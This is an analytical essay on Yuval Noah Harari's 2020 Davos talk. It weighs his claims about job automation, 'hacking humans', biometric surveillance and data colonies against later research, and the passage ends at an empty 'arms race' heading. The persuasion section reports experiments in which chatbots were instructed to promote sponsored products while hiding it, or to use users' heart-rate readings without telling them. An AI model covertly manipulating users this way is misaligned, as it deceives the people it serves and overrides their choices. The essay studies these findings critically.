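# Yuval Noah Harari's Davos 2020 talk "How to Survive the 21st Century"

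## What was the talk, and what did Harari argue?

"How to Survive the 21st Century" is a talk that the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave on 23 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political, business and other leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Harari told them that nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption threaten the human species. He said little about the first two and focused on technology, especially what governments and companies might do with artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. The Forum published the text as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020).

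### The setting

The 2020 meeting was the Forum's fiftieth and ran for four days from 21 January. *Huawei CEO* (2020), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, lists the meeting's usual subjects as trade, tech regulation, growth and climate change. Harari taught history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and had started out as a specialist in medieval and military history. He owed his place on the programme to three bestsellers for general readers, *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. The World Economic Forum's profile *Yuval Noah Harari* puts their sales at more than 20 million copies. Sapienship, an organisation he co-founded in 2019, says it focuses on the same three threats as the talk. He had given an earlier talk on the same stage, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018).

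Harari asked for twenty minutes and spoke for nearly 24, according to the World Economic Forum's video, *How to survive the 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020). Orit Gadiesh, the chairman of the consulting firm Bain & Company (*Davos 2020*, 2020), afterwards led a discussion between Harari and Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands. The whole session lasted about 50 minutes. The talk seems to have taken place on Thursday 23 January, the date in the Forum's photo caption. The Forum's *Dispatches from the frontline of the 'war on nature'* (2020) also lists it among the highlights of day three. *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020), on the news site The Sociable, puts it on Wednesday, apparently by mistake.

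Harari had covered much of the same material on Tuesday, in a debate with Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In the transcript, Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), he sometimes explains claims that he only asserted in Thursday's talk.

### The argument in order

Harari developed only one of his three threats, and in the talk he gave his reason in a single sentence. Nuclear war and ecological collapse were "already familiar", so he would explain the unfamiliar one. He had told Ren's audience more, saying that everybody knows an all-out nuclear war has no winner, whereas with AI "the danger is not so obvious" and some actors expect an enormous benefit. A danger that looks like an opportunity does need more explaining. But Harari never told his listeners how a nuclear war might start, how ecological collapse might come about, or how likely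 he thought either was. A journal later printed a version of the talk as *How to survive the 21st century*. Its abstract also names three existential threats, but they are social and economic upheaval, inequality due to AI, and digital dictatorships, all of which come from the technology part of the talk.

Harari began that part with work. He expected automation to destroy jobs again and again, perhaps faster than people can retrain, and to leave a "useless class" with no value to the economic and political system. Automation could also divide the world into a few rich high-tech hubs and other states that go bankrupt or become "data colonies", formally independent but controlled by whoever holds the data on their people and leaders. He then argued that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could "hack humans", that is, know people better than they know themselves.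 A government with that ability could run a digital dictatorship that monitors everyone all the time. Even if people prevent such regimes, they may still hand their personal choices to algorithms. Finally, he said that governments and companies may start to redesign human biology.

Harari called for nations to cooperate on some shared rules, since humanity would lose an AI arms race whoever won it. He ended by discussing war and peace. Until recent decades, he said, any two neighbours might fight the next year, whereas peace now means that war is implausible. He compared the global order to a house that everybody inhabits and nobody repairs. If it collapses and people return to constant war with twenty-first-century weapons, he said, "our species will probably annihilate itself", and perhaps rats will rebuild civilisation. This is the only point in the talk where he described humanity dying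 out, and the cause he gave was war.

Two of Harari's jokes referred to a news story that was two days old. He said surveillance would not spare the rich, "just ask Jeff Bezos", and a little later advised the audience not to open a suspicious WhatsApp message "from some Prince". The Guardian had reported on the Tuesday night that someone hacked the phone of Bezos, the head of Amazon, through an infected video from the Saudi crown prince's WhatsApp account, as Hackett (2020) recounted in *U.N. calls for 'immediate investigation' into Jeff Bezos phone hack*. The next day, two human rights experts of the United Nations (2020) said they were "gravely concerned". The Saudi embassy called the allegation "absurd", and the forensic finding behind it was stated with only "medium to high confidence", according to the technology site Verdict. Harari joked as if the matter were settled. He wanted powerful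 people to fear for themselves, and went straight on to Stalin's USSR, where the state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else. But the Bezos story was about a hacked phone, and Harari had said on the Tuesday that hacking phones and bank accounts mattered less than hacking people.

Harari hedged these claims unevenly. He said he was describing "far more primitive AI" that could already upset the global balance, not "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans". He presented his pictures of the future as possibilities rather than prophecies, since "technology is never deterministic". He supported this with a decent historical argument that people in the twentieth century used the same industrial technology to build fascist dictatorships, communist regimes and liberal democracies. This is hard to square with the predictions he made without qualification,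 such as that automation "will soon eliminate millions upon millions of jobs". A charitable reading is that Harari thought the technology was certain to arrive but that people could still choose how to use it.

Harari later dropped his caveat about robots. Back at Davos in January 2026, he called AI "an agent" and "not just another tool", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Later in the session, which is also on video as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who took a British king's country after he invited them to fight for him.

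### When the computer says no

Harari's argument about personal choice concerns free countries and does not depend on a dictator. He said authority is already shifting from people to algorithms. Billions of people trust Facebook's algorithm on what is new, Google's on what is true, Netflix's on what to watch, and Amazon's or Alibaba's on what to buy. Similar systems might soon tell them where to work and whom to marry, and decide whether a company hires someone, a bank grants a loan or the central bank raises interest rates. Harari argued that anyone who asks why will be told only that "the computer says no", because the human brain does not have enough biological knowledge, computing power or data to follow the computer's decision.

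His main example was finance. He guessed that one per cent of people understand the financial system now, "to be very generous", and predicted that in a couple of decades the number would be "exactly zero". He argued that if nobody can follow the reasons for an interest rate, nobody can judge the policy, and citizens no longer understand public affairs or control their own lives.

This argument conflates advice with decisions. A viewer can ignore a film recommendation, but an applicant who is refused a loan must live with the bank's decision to trust the software, whether or not he trusts it himself. So in the cases that matter most, authority moves because an institution decides to move it, and the institution could decide otherwise. A bank could use a scoring rule that its own staff can explain, and a legislature could require it to. Harari blamed the limits of the brain for what is, in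 the case of the loan, at least partly the lender's choice. The interest rate is a harder case, because a central bank that rejected a better forecast in favour of one it understood would make worse policy, so it would be strongly tempted to rely on forecasts it didn't understand. Harari gave no source for the one per cent figure, so its fall to zero is a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

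The Canadian bank RBC (2020), commenting from the meeting, also objected that Harari "assumes global sway by these firms", while Europe was going its own way on data regulation and digital taxes and America was likely to make things difficult for Chinese companies. This objection concerns who owns the algorithms. It does little to weaken the central claim, because a European bank with European software can still turn someone down for reasons that nobody can state.

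Harari predicted that the financial system would be beyond human understanding by around 2040. In the 2026 session he still treated this as something to prepare for, and he granted that "at the present moment, we still think better".

### Philosophical bankruptcy and engineered humans

Harari said people are used to thinking of life as a "drama of decision-making", and asked what meaning it will have once algorithms make most decisions. He thought philosophers had no model of such an existence, and called this "philosophical bankruptcy". Philosophers usually produce fanciful ideas, and politicians explain that they lack the means to carry them out. Harari argued that information technology and biotechnology have reversed this by giving politicians the means to create heaven or hell, while philosophers have trouble imagining what either would look like. He warned that people may fall for naïve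 utopias if they cannot picture the new heaven, and that if they cannot picture the new hell, they may find themselves inside it "with no way out".

Harari named no philosopher and discussed no theory, which makes the charge hard to test. There is at least one counterexample. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists an "unrecoverable dystopia" among the ways humanity could lose its future, which is very close to Harari's hell. But this is only a category, and Harari wanted descriptions good enough to guide people's choices.

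The passage on biology was older material. Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), a summary of a talk he gave in New York three years earlier, already describes humankind replacing natural selection with "intelligent design", meaning design by humans, and creating the first inorganic life. At Davos he added a worry about who would direct these changes. He argued that governments, corporations and armies would pay to enhance the skills they need, such as intelligence and discipline, and neglect compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality, which they need less. Engineered people might then be clever and disciplined but short of those other qualities. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because the institutions buying enhancements would choose what is useful to them.

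The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan gave reasons to doubt that these customers could get what they ordered in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). She was criticizing a passage in *Sapiens* on designing better humans, but her point also applies to the talk. Scientists have linked low activity of one gene, MAO-A, to aggression, yet plenty of people with low activity are not violent, and children with it often thrive in loving homes. Discipline and compassion are unlikely to be simpler, so an army that tried to breed obedience might spend a lot of money without getting it. Harari was also vague about timing. He told the Thursday audience that godlike powers over life would come "in the coming decades", two days after agreeing with Ren that humans and computers were unlikely to merge within twenty or thirty years. His point about the customers still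 holds, but it concerns a more distant future than anything else in the talk.

### Are all three threats existential?

"Existential" had two meanings in the talk. Harari used it of dangers to the survival of the species, and then spent most of his time on dangers to "the very meaning of human life". Researchers who study such risks use the word more narrowly. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could happen through extinction, through a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, or through a dystopia that nobody can leave. He also estimated how likely various causes are to bring one about in the next hundred years, and put the total at 1 in 6. A researcher who writes as MichaelA went through the figures in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Next to Harari's talk they look like this:

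| Danger | Place in Harari's talk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | One of the three threats, barely developed | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Part of "ecological collapse", barely developed | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | Part of "ecological collapse", barely developed | about 1 in 1,000 |
| AI that does not share human aims | Set aside as science fiction | about 1 in 10 |
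| Other human-made risks, dystopias among them | Digital dictatorship, at length | about 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | Absent | about 1 in 30 |
| Natural pandemics | Absent | about 1 in 10,000 |

These are Ord's personal judgements. He asked readers to take from them only the right order of magnitude, and MichaelA doubted that anyone can be sure even of that.

Nuclear war and ecological collapse both qualify as existential risks under Ord's definition, though with low probability. Ord, like Harari, saw the most danger in technology, but he was thinking chiefly of an AI system that seizes control of the future, which Harari had told his audience he wasn't talking about. Most of the harms Harari did talk about don't meet the definition. Mass unemployment and life in a data colony would be dreadful, but people could recover from either. A digital dictatorship would meet the definition if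 nobody could ever bring it down, but apart from his remark about a hell with no way out, Harari offered no argument that it would be permanent.

It is harder to say whether Ord shares Harari's concern about authority shifting to algorithms. Ord mentions the risk of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" in which AI systems receive more and more power, and Harari's examples of banks and central banks could be early stages of it. MichaelA could not work out whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes that case. So Harari and Ord both emphasize technology, but their reasons only partly overlap.

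### The missing pandemic

Harari gave his talk on 23 January 2020, the day Wuhan locked down, and did not discuss epidemics. At ten that morning, the city stopped its buses, subway, ferries and long-distance coaches and closed its airport and railway stations to departing passengers (Wuhan Prevention and Control Headquarters, *Wuhan Travel and Movement Restrictions*, 2020). The new coronavirus had by then killed 17 people and infected hundreds, as Elegant (2020) reported in Fortune that day, and two neighbouring cities came under a travel ban within hours. The evening before, the World Health Organization had put off a decision on a global emergency, according to DW's *China locks down city at center of virus outbreak* (2020).

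*Homo Deus* (2016) suggests why in its opening chapter, *The New Human Agenda*. Harari argued there that humanity had reined in famine, plague and war, and that other projects would replace them on the agenda. Much of the Davos passage on peace comes from that chapter, including the "law of the jungle" and the comparison between sugar and gunpowder. In the pages on plague, just before that material, he judged it likely that major epidemics would endanger humankind in future "only if humankind itself creates them, in the service of some ruthless ideology".

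Narayanan compared that sentence with the more than six million official Covid deaths and pointed out that it was wrong whether the virus came from the wild or from a laboratory. She is right that the forecast was bad, but she left out a warning Harari gave about a paragraph earlier. He wrote that nobody could be certain an unknown flu strain would not sweep the globe and kill millions, and that if one did, people would rightly call it a human failure. The warning was sound, but Harari presented the forecast as his conclusion.

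Leaving natural disease off a list of existential threats in Ord's sense is defensible, because Ord rated it ten times less dangerous than nuclear war, and Covid, despite its many deaths, did not come near to ending civilisation. Leaving out engineered disease is harder to defend. Ord rated it about thirty times more dangerous than nuclear war, and Harari had warned in the same chapter that armies and terrorists might build "doomsday pathogens". It would have fitted easily under technological disruption, but at Davos he spoke of biotechnology only as a means of reading people, redesigning them or creating new forms of life, not as a way to turn germs into weapons.

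## What does "hacking humans" mean, and can it be done?

In Thursday's talk Harari condensed his claim about hacking humans into what he thought might be "the defining equation of life in the twenty-first century":

B × C × D = AHH

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power and D for data. AHH stands for the ability to hack humans, and is also a cry of alarm. Harari did not define the factors further. Judging by his examples, biological knowledge means knowing how bodies and brains produce feelings and decisions, and data means records of particular people, from their pulse to their medical history.

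Harari multiplied the factors, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. A government that held a file on every citizen but knew no biology could not hack anyone. Multiplying also means that the ability to hack humans can grow quickly, since a tenfold increase in each factor increases it a thousandfold. This fits Harari's account, in which the Gestapo and the KGB wanted this power but never had it, while some governments and companies will soon have it over everybody.

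But nobody can put numbers into the equation, because there is no unit of biological knowledge and no scale for the ability to hack. Harari also gave no reason why doubling the data should help exactly as much as doubling the computing power. In his debate with Ren two days earlier, he had said that hacking takes "especially a lot of data", which suggests he didn't think the two help equally. So the equation is a rule of thumb that hacking people takes biological knowledge, computing power and data. That is still worth testing, because one clear case of hacking people without biological knowledge, or without data, would refute it.

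The equation also leaves open how much ability counts as hacking. According to Huawei's transcript, Harari said in the debate that nobody can predict anything perfectly, but companies and governments "just have to do it better than me". How hard that is depends on the choice. Many people overestimate how often they will go to the gym, and software that tracks their phones could easily make a better prediction. Predicting how people will vote tomorrow better than they can themselves would be much harder if they have already decided. The standard makes less sense for manipulation, where it is more natural to compare the software with a human persuader. Harari thought the world was "very close" to this point, though a few minutes later he said he was no technologist and asked the people in the hall whether it was true.

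### The bracelet

Harari's main illustration was an imagined North Korea around 2040, where everybody has to wear a bracelet that constantly tracks their blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity. A listener claps and smiles at the leader's radio speech, but the bracelet shows that he is angry, and the next day he is in the gulag. Harari expected such a digital dictatorship to be worse than any totalitarian regime so far.

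The story conflates three abilities. The state reads an emotion from the body. It then treats the emotion as a sign of future behavior, because a regime that jails an angry listener is worried about what he might do later. The arrest also changes other people's choices, since everyone who hears of it behaves more carefully. A government could have some of these abilities without the others. For example, if North Koreans believe that the bracelet works, they will fear it whether or not it does. Elsewhere in the talk, Harari had in mind a subtler form of control than fear, in which a system knows people well enough to steer them without threats.

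### Reading emotions

Narayanan argued in Current Affairs that the bracelet could not work. She was answering a version Harari told during the pandemic, in which a government makes citizens wear sensors to stop an epidemic and then learns what makes them laugh, cry or rage. She objected that the same bodily signal goes with many different feelings. An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can each make the heart beat faster, so a pulse reading means little to someone who doesn't know the circumstances. She argued that neither extra sensors nor cameras pointed at people's faces would solve this, and that engineers may never build a machine that infers what a person feels.

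She relied on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that emotions such as anger have no fixed signature in the body. Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions in adults and measured responses such as heart rate. The participants' bodies reacted, but the pattern of reactions did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another and varied a good deal within a single emotion. Barrett and four other scientists (2019) reached a similar conclusion about faces. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't scowl.

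This objection applies less to Harari's bracelet than Narayanan suggested, because the state has some context. It knows what is on the radio, and it can compare a listener's pulse during the speech with their pulse during the weather forecast. But a loyal citizen who is thrilled, or afraid of being misread, will also have a racing heart.

Even a fairly accurate bracelet would also make many errors. Suppose 25 million people hear the speech, one in a hundred is angry, and the bracelet judges nine in ten people correctly, whether they are angry or not. It would catch 225,000 angry listeners and wrongly accuse 2,475,000 others, so only about one in twelve of the accused would actually be angry. No regime could imprison that many people after every speech, but it could use the bracelet to decide whom to watch more closely, and a dictator may not mind a lot of mistakes. Barrett's findings are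 strong evidence against Harari's claim that "they know what you actually feel", but a regime could still use the bracelet against the people wearing it.

The European Union's AI Act reflects the same scientific doubts, and its preamble mentions the limited reliability of emotion recognition. Since February 2025, the Act has banned inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so even in Europe it would not necessarily stop the kind of state surveillance Harari described.

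### Predicting choices

Harari said that someone who hacked him would know his personality type, political views and sexual preferences. There was already some evidence that computers could judge personality. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, 2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A statistical model estimated the scores of those who also shared their Facebook likes, and friends of some volunteers filled in a shorter questionnaire about them. The model's estimates correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model needed ten likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a husband or wife.

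This falls short of Harari's standard, though it looks similar. The test compared the model's judgments with what the volunteers said about themselves, so the model could at best agree with them. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell also checked how well the scores tracked things like health and substance use, and for a few of these the model did better than the volunteers' own questionnaires, which comes closer to the standard. But a general personality questionnaire is an indirect way to find out whether someone takes drugs, and the volunteers could simply have answered that question.

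Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) have since tried the same thing with a language model. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had the model answer survey questions as each of them would. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later, so people were still the better guide to themselves. These studies support a more modest claim, that software can judge a stranger more accurately than some of his friends can, using clicks and conversation without any measurements of his body.

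### Changing choices

Most of the recent evidence concerns persuasion, and several teams have tested whether knowing about someone makes it easier to persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short online debates against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who lacked the details. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the details than without.

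The paper originally reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but that result came from a calculation error. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had a 48.7 per cent advantage with the data over GPT-4 without it, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The data may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds of persuasion, and the experiment was too small to show which.

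A much larger study suggests that the true effect of personalisation is small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models tried to change British adults' minds on 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on profiles with nine further personal details. Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Models told simply to be persuasive shifted opinion by 8.34 points, and those told to use facts and evidence shifted it by 10.60. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift remained a month later.

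Smaller studies of tailoring have had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic appeals in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, so a persuader with inaccurate data may do better to use generic messages.

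Chatbots seem to persuade better than people do because they supply a lot of information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set language models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for doing well, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found no overall difference between models and humans, but it pooled studies with very different models and set-ups. At least in written conversation,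 the best models now persuade better than the humans it makes sense to compare them with.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they choose to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether British adults would sign a real petition with their name and email address after a chat with an AI. In the larger of two experiments, a persuasive chat raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds didn't win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot mainly got willing people to act. The researchers also paid participants to talk to the chatbot, and signing a petition takes little effort.

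Companies can use this to sell products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose a sponsored product 26.8 per cent of the time when a chatbot merely listed such products first, and 40.7 per cent of the time when the experimenters told it to promote them and hide that it was doing so. The EU's AI Act bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering a shopper towards the wrong product probably isn't harmful enough to be banned.

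### A chatbot that takes your pulse

None of the chatbots above used readings from the body. The closest test of Harari's idea is a small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the readings, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the readings. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

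The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings through the bracelet. Wei and colleagues treat the readings as ambiguous. The sensing chatbot also had extra instructions and argued in a different style, with fewer questions and more flat statements. The experiment did not include a chatbot with the same instructions and invented readings, which might have done just as well.

In the debate with Ren, Harari proposed an "anti-virus for the mind" that alerts people when somebody tries to manipulate them. The results after disclosure suggest that such an alert may make people think less of a persuader without making them any harder to persuade. Once participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was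 doing". The disclosure always came halfway through, so the lower ratings may partly reflect the order of the conversations.

### Does the equation survive?

If persuasion counts as hacking, the equation is wrong, and not only about biological knowledge. Because the equation multiplies its factors, a chatbot with no biological knowledge and no data on the person should have no power, yet such chatbots shift opinion by about ten points. Ten times the computing power should also multiply the effect by ten, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only 1.59 extra points of persuasion. In the same study, a small open model drafted several replies at each turn and a second model picked the most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, level with a version of OpenAI's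 far larger GPT-4o.

Someone defending Harari could say that B should cover general knowledge of human nature, which language models have picked up from enormous amounts of text, and that D should include that text. The equation then holds, but it no longer gives any special reason to fear biometric sensors. A better defence is that arguing with people isn't hacking them. A voter who changes his mind after hearing twenty facts about housing policy has not lost control of his mind. This defence applies to many of the conversations in these studies, but not to the chatbot that hid its sales pitch, and it is weaker where the facts are wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

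Harari's equation holds up best for the bracelet. To learn what people are hiding, a government would need biological knowledge, computing power and data together, and nobody has the necessary biological knowledge yet. For changing people's minds, the equation lists the wrong requirements.

### From sensors to words

When Harari returned to Davos in January 2026, his emphasis had changed. In 2020 he warned that rulers and companies would use "far more primitive AI" to read people's bodies. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the 2026 session, he did not mention biometric data and warned instead about AI itself, which he described as an agent that "can lie and manipulate". He compared it to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. His main argument was that humans took over the world by using words to get strangers to cooperate, and that AI will soon use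 words better than humans do. He concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion.

The research on chatbots fits this version much better than the equation, because the models persuaded people using only text. But Harari's conclusion goes well beyond these findings. Beating a champion debater in a 15-minute chat is not the same as taking over a legal system, in which judges decide which arguments count and the police enforce the result.

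Harari also treats feelings in opposite ways in the two talks. In 2020 he described a bracelet that would expose people's hidden feelings. In 2026 he said there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", even if they can describe love better than any poet, and suggested that humanity's place in the future may depend on how much people value the feelings they cannot put into words.

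## Has AI divided the world as Harari warned?

### The useless class

Harari asked his audience to imagine a fifty-year-old truck driver who has lost their job to a self-driving vehicle. There are new jobs in designing software or teaching yoga to engineers, but it is hard to see how the driver would get one. Retraining once would not be enough, because Harari expected "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions" rather than one upheaval after which the job market settles down. People who can't keep up would fall into the useless class. Harari said that irrelevance is much worse than exploitation, but didn't explain why. Presumably he meant that exploited workers have some power because somebody needs their work and they can refuse to do it, while people whose work nobody wants would achieve nothing by striking.

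This argument moves too quickly from the economy to politics. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Unemployed drivers could likewise vote for a party that promised them an income. In Tuesday's debate, Ren made the related point that "creating more wealth is better than creating less", and that sharing it fairly is "a matter of policy and law". But both replies hold only if the losers live in the country that gets the wealth and have a say in how it is spent. They don't apply to a Mexican textile worker whose job moves to California, or to anyone in a dictatorship.

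Driverless trucks have arrived slowly. The American company Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Its manufacturing partner hopes to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The United States has about two million drivers of heavy trucks. Even if each new vehicle did the work of three drivers, a year's production at that rate would replace only about 3,000. Paxton also notes that drivers are getting harder to hire. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

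There is no sign of a useless class in American employment figures so far. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but employers also cut 6,000 jobs and the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, and some of them are the closest thing to Harari's useless class. In August there were 441,000 "discouraged workers", who want a job but believe there is none for them, and 1.9 million people had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Neither number had changed much from the month before.

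Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. Using a model, Goldman estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Even at that rate for the whole period, the total would be under half a million, well short of Harari's "millions upon millions". Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centres was 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, layoffs blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

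The calm may not last. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports Goldman's forecast that most of these layoffs would likely come only in a recession. One in 11 would be some 15 million people in an American workforce of about 170 million. Harari said "soon", which few listeners in January 2020 would have taken to mean the 2030s.

Harari was half right to choose a fifty-year-old as his example. A Goldman study, reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), found that workers aged 35 and over who lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers. For younger people the gap was about three weeks. Five extra weeks is a hardship, but not the permanent irrelevance Harari warned of. Lichtenberg also cites Stanford researchers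 who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. So AI may be doing more to stop young people getting a first job than to put older people out of work.

Harari's worry about retraining has better support. *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (World Economic Forum, 2026) surveyed more than 1,500 large employers, who expect the world economy to create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million by 2032. AI accounts for a net gain of only 0.4 million. The previous edition, *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), put the totals at 170 million created and 92 million displaced by 2030. Employers now expect that 14 in every 100 workers will need training and probably not get it, up from 11. Moving to a similar job often won't help, since 44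 per cent of the jobs most similar to a declining one are declining too. These figures are employers' expectations, not measurements, and the same employers decide whom to train.

*Workforce in motion* (2026), a report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million workers in the United States may have to change occupation over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Harari's driver would have reason to hesitate before retraining in software, because the Forum now lists web developers and software testers among the fastest-declining jobs. The largest job gains are in farm work, construction, nursing and serving food. The evidence for a cascade of ever bigger disruptions is weak. Employers expect 40 per cent of workers' core skills to change within five years, almost the same as the 39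 per cent they expected in the last survey.

### Data colonies

Harari expected a similar division between countries. In the nineteenth century, he said, a few countries such as Britain and Japan industrialised first, then conquered and exploited most of the world, and the leaders in AI might do the same. Poor countries could lose their advantage in cheap labour once it costs less to make textiles or cars in California than in Mexico. He said they could also lose their independence, without any soldiers being sent, if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist, including their affairs and corrupt dealings.

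Industry cannot explain the start of Britain's empire in India, because the East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before Britain had many factories. But the same case supports Harari's remark to Ren's audience that there is no clear border between commercial and political imperialism, since the company was a business that ended up governing millions of people.

Mexico has so far fared better than in Harari's example. It overtook China in 2023 as the largest source of American goods imports, helped by tariffs on Chinese products and by companies moving production closer to the United States. Cheap automated factories may still come, but trade policy has affected Mexican exporters more than AI has. Harari's prediction that AI would create immense wealth in a few hubs looks more accurate. Goldman expects companies to invest more than $1 trillion in AI worldwide in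 2026, and puts annual American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to describe an economic system that they thought already existed, whereas Harari was warning about a loss of sovereignty. Couldry and Mejias argue that historical colonialism seized land, resources and labour, and that companies now take human life itself as a raw material, by turning everything people do into data and profiting from it. This happens to people in California as much as in Brazil, and it requires neither blackmail nor a foreign power. Evidence that Facebook profits from Brazilians' data supports their claim, but it doesn't show that Brazil is a data colony in Harari's sense.

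RBC's *Day Four at Davos* (2020) objects that regional regulation limits the big platforms' reach. This is a good reply for the European Union, whose market is too valuable for companies to leave, but a weaker one for Egypt, one of the countries Harari named in the debate. A data protection law also does little against spies, who collect data without consent.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of one country controlling another in the way Harari described, though there are known cases of personal data being collected on a large scale. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Such records can cover debts, drug use and mental health. American officials blamed China. In 2020 newspapers reported on a leaked database from Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen, with entries on about 2.4 million people, including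 politicians and judges. Much of it was copied from public sources. Neither case is known to have given China control over another country's decisions. Successful blackmail would stay secret, so the lack of a known case is only modest evidence against Harari. But blackmailing a whole political class would be much harder to hide than blackmailing one judge, and if Beijing and San Francisco both hold the files, each can expose the politicians the other controls.

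### The arms race

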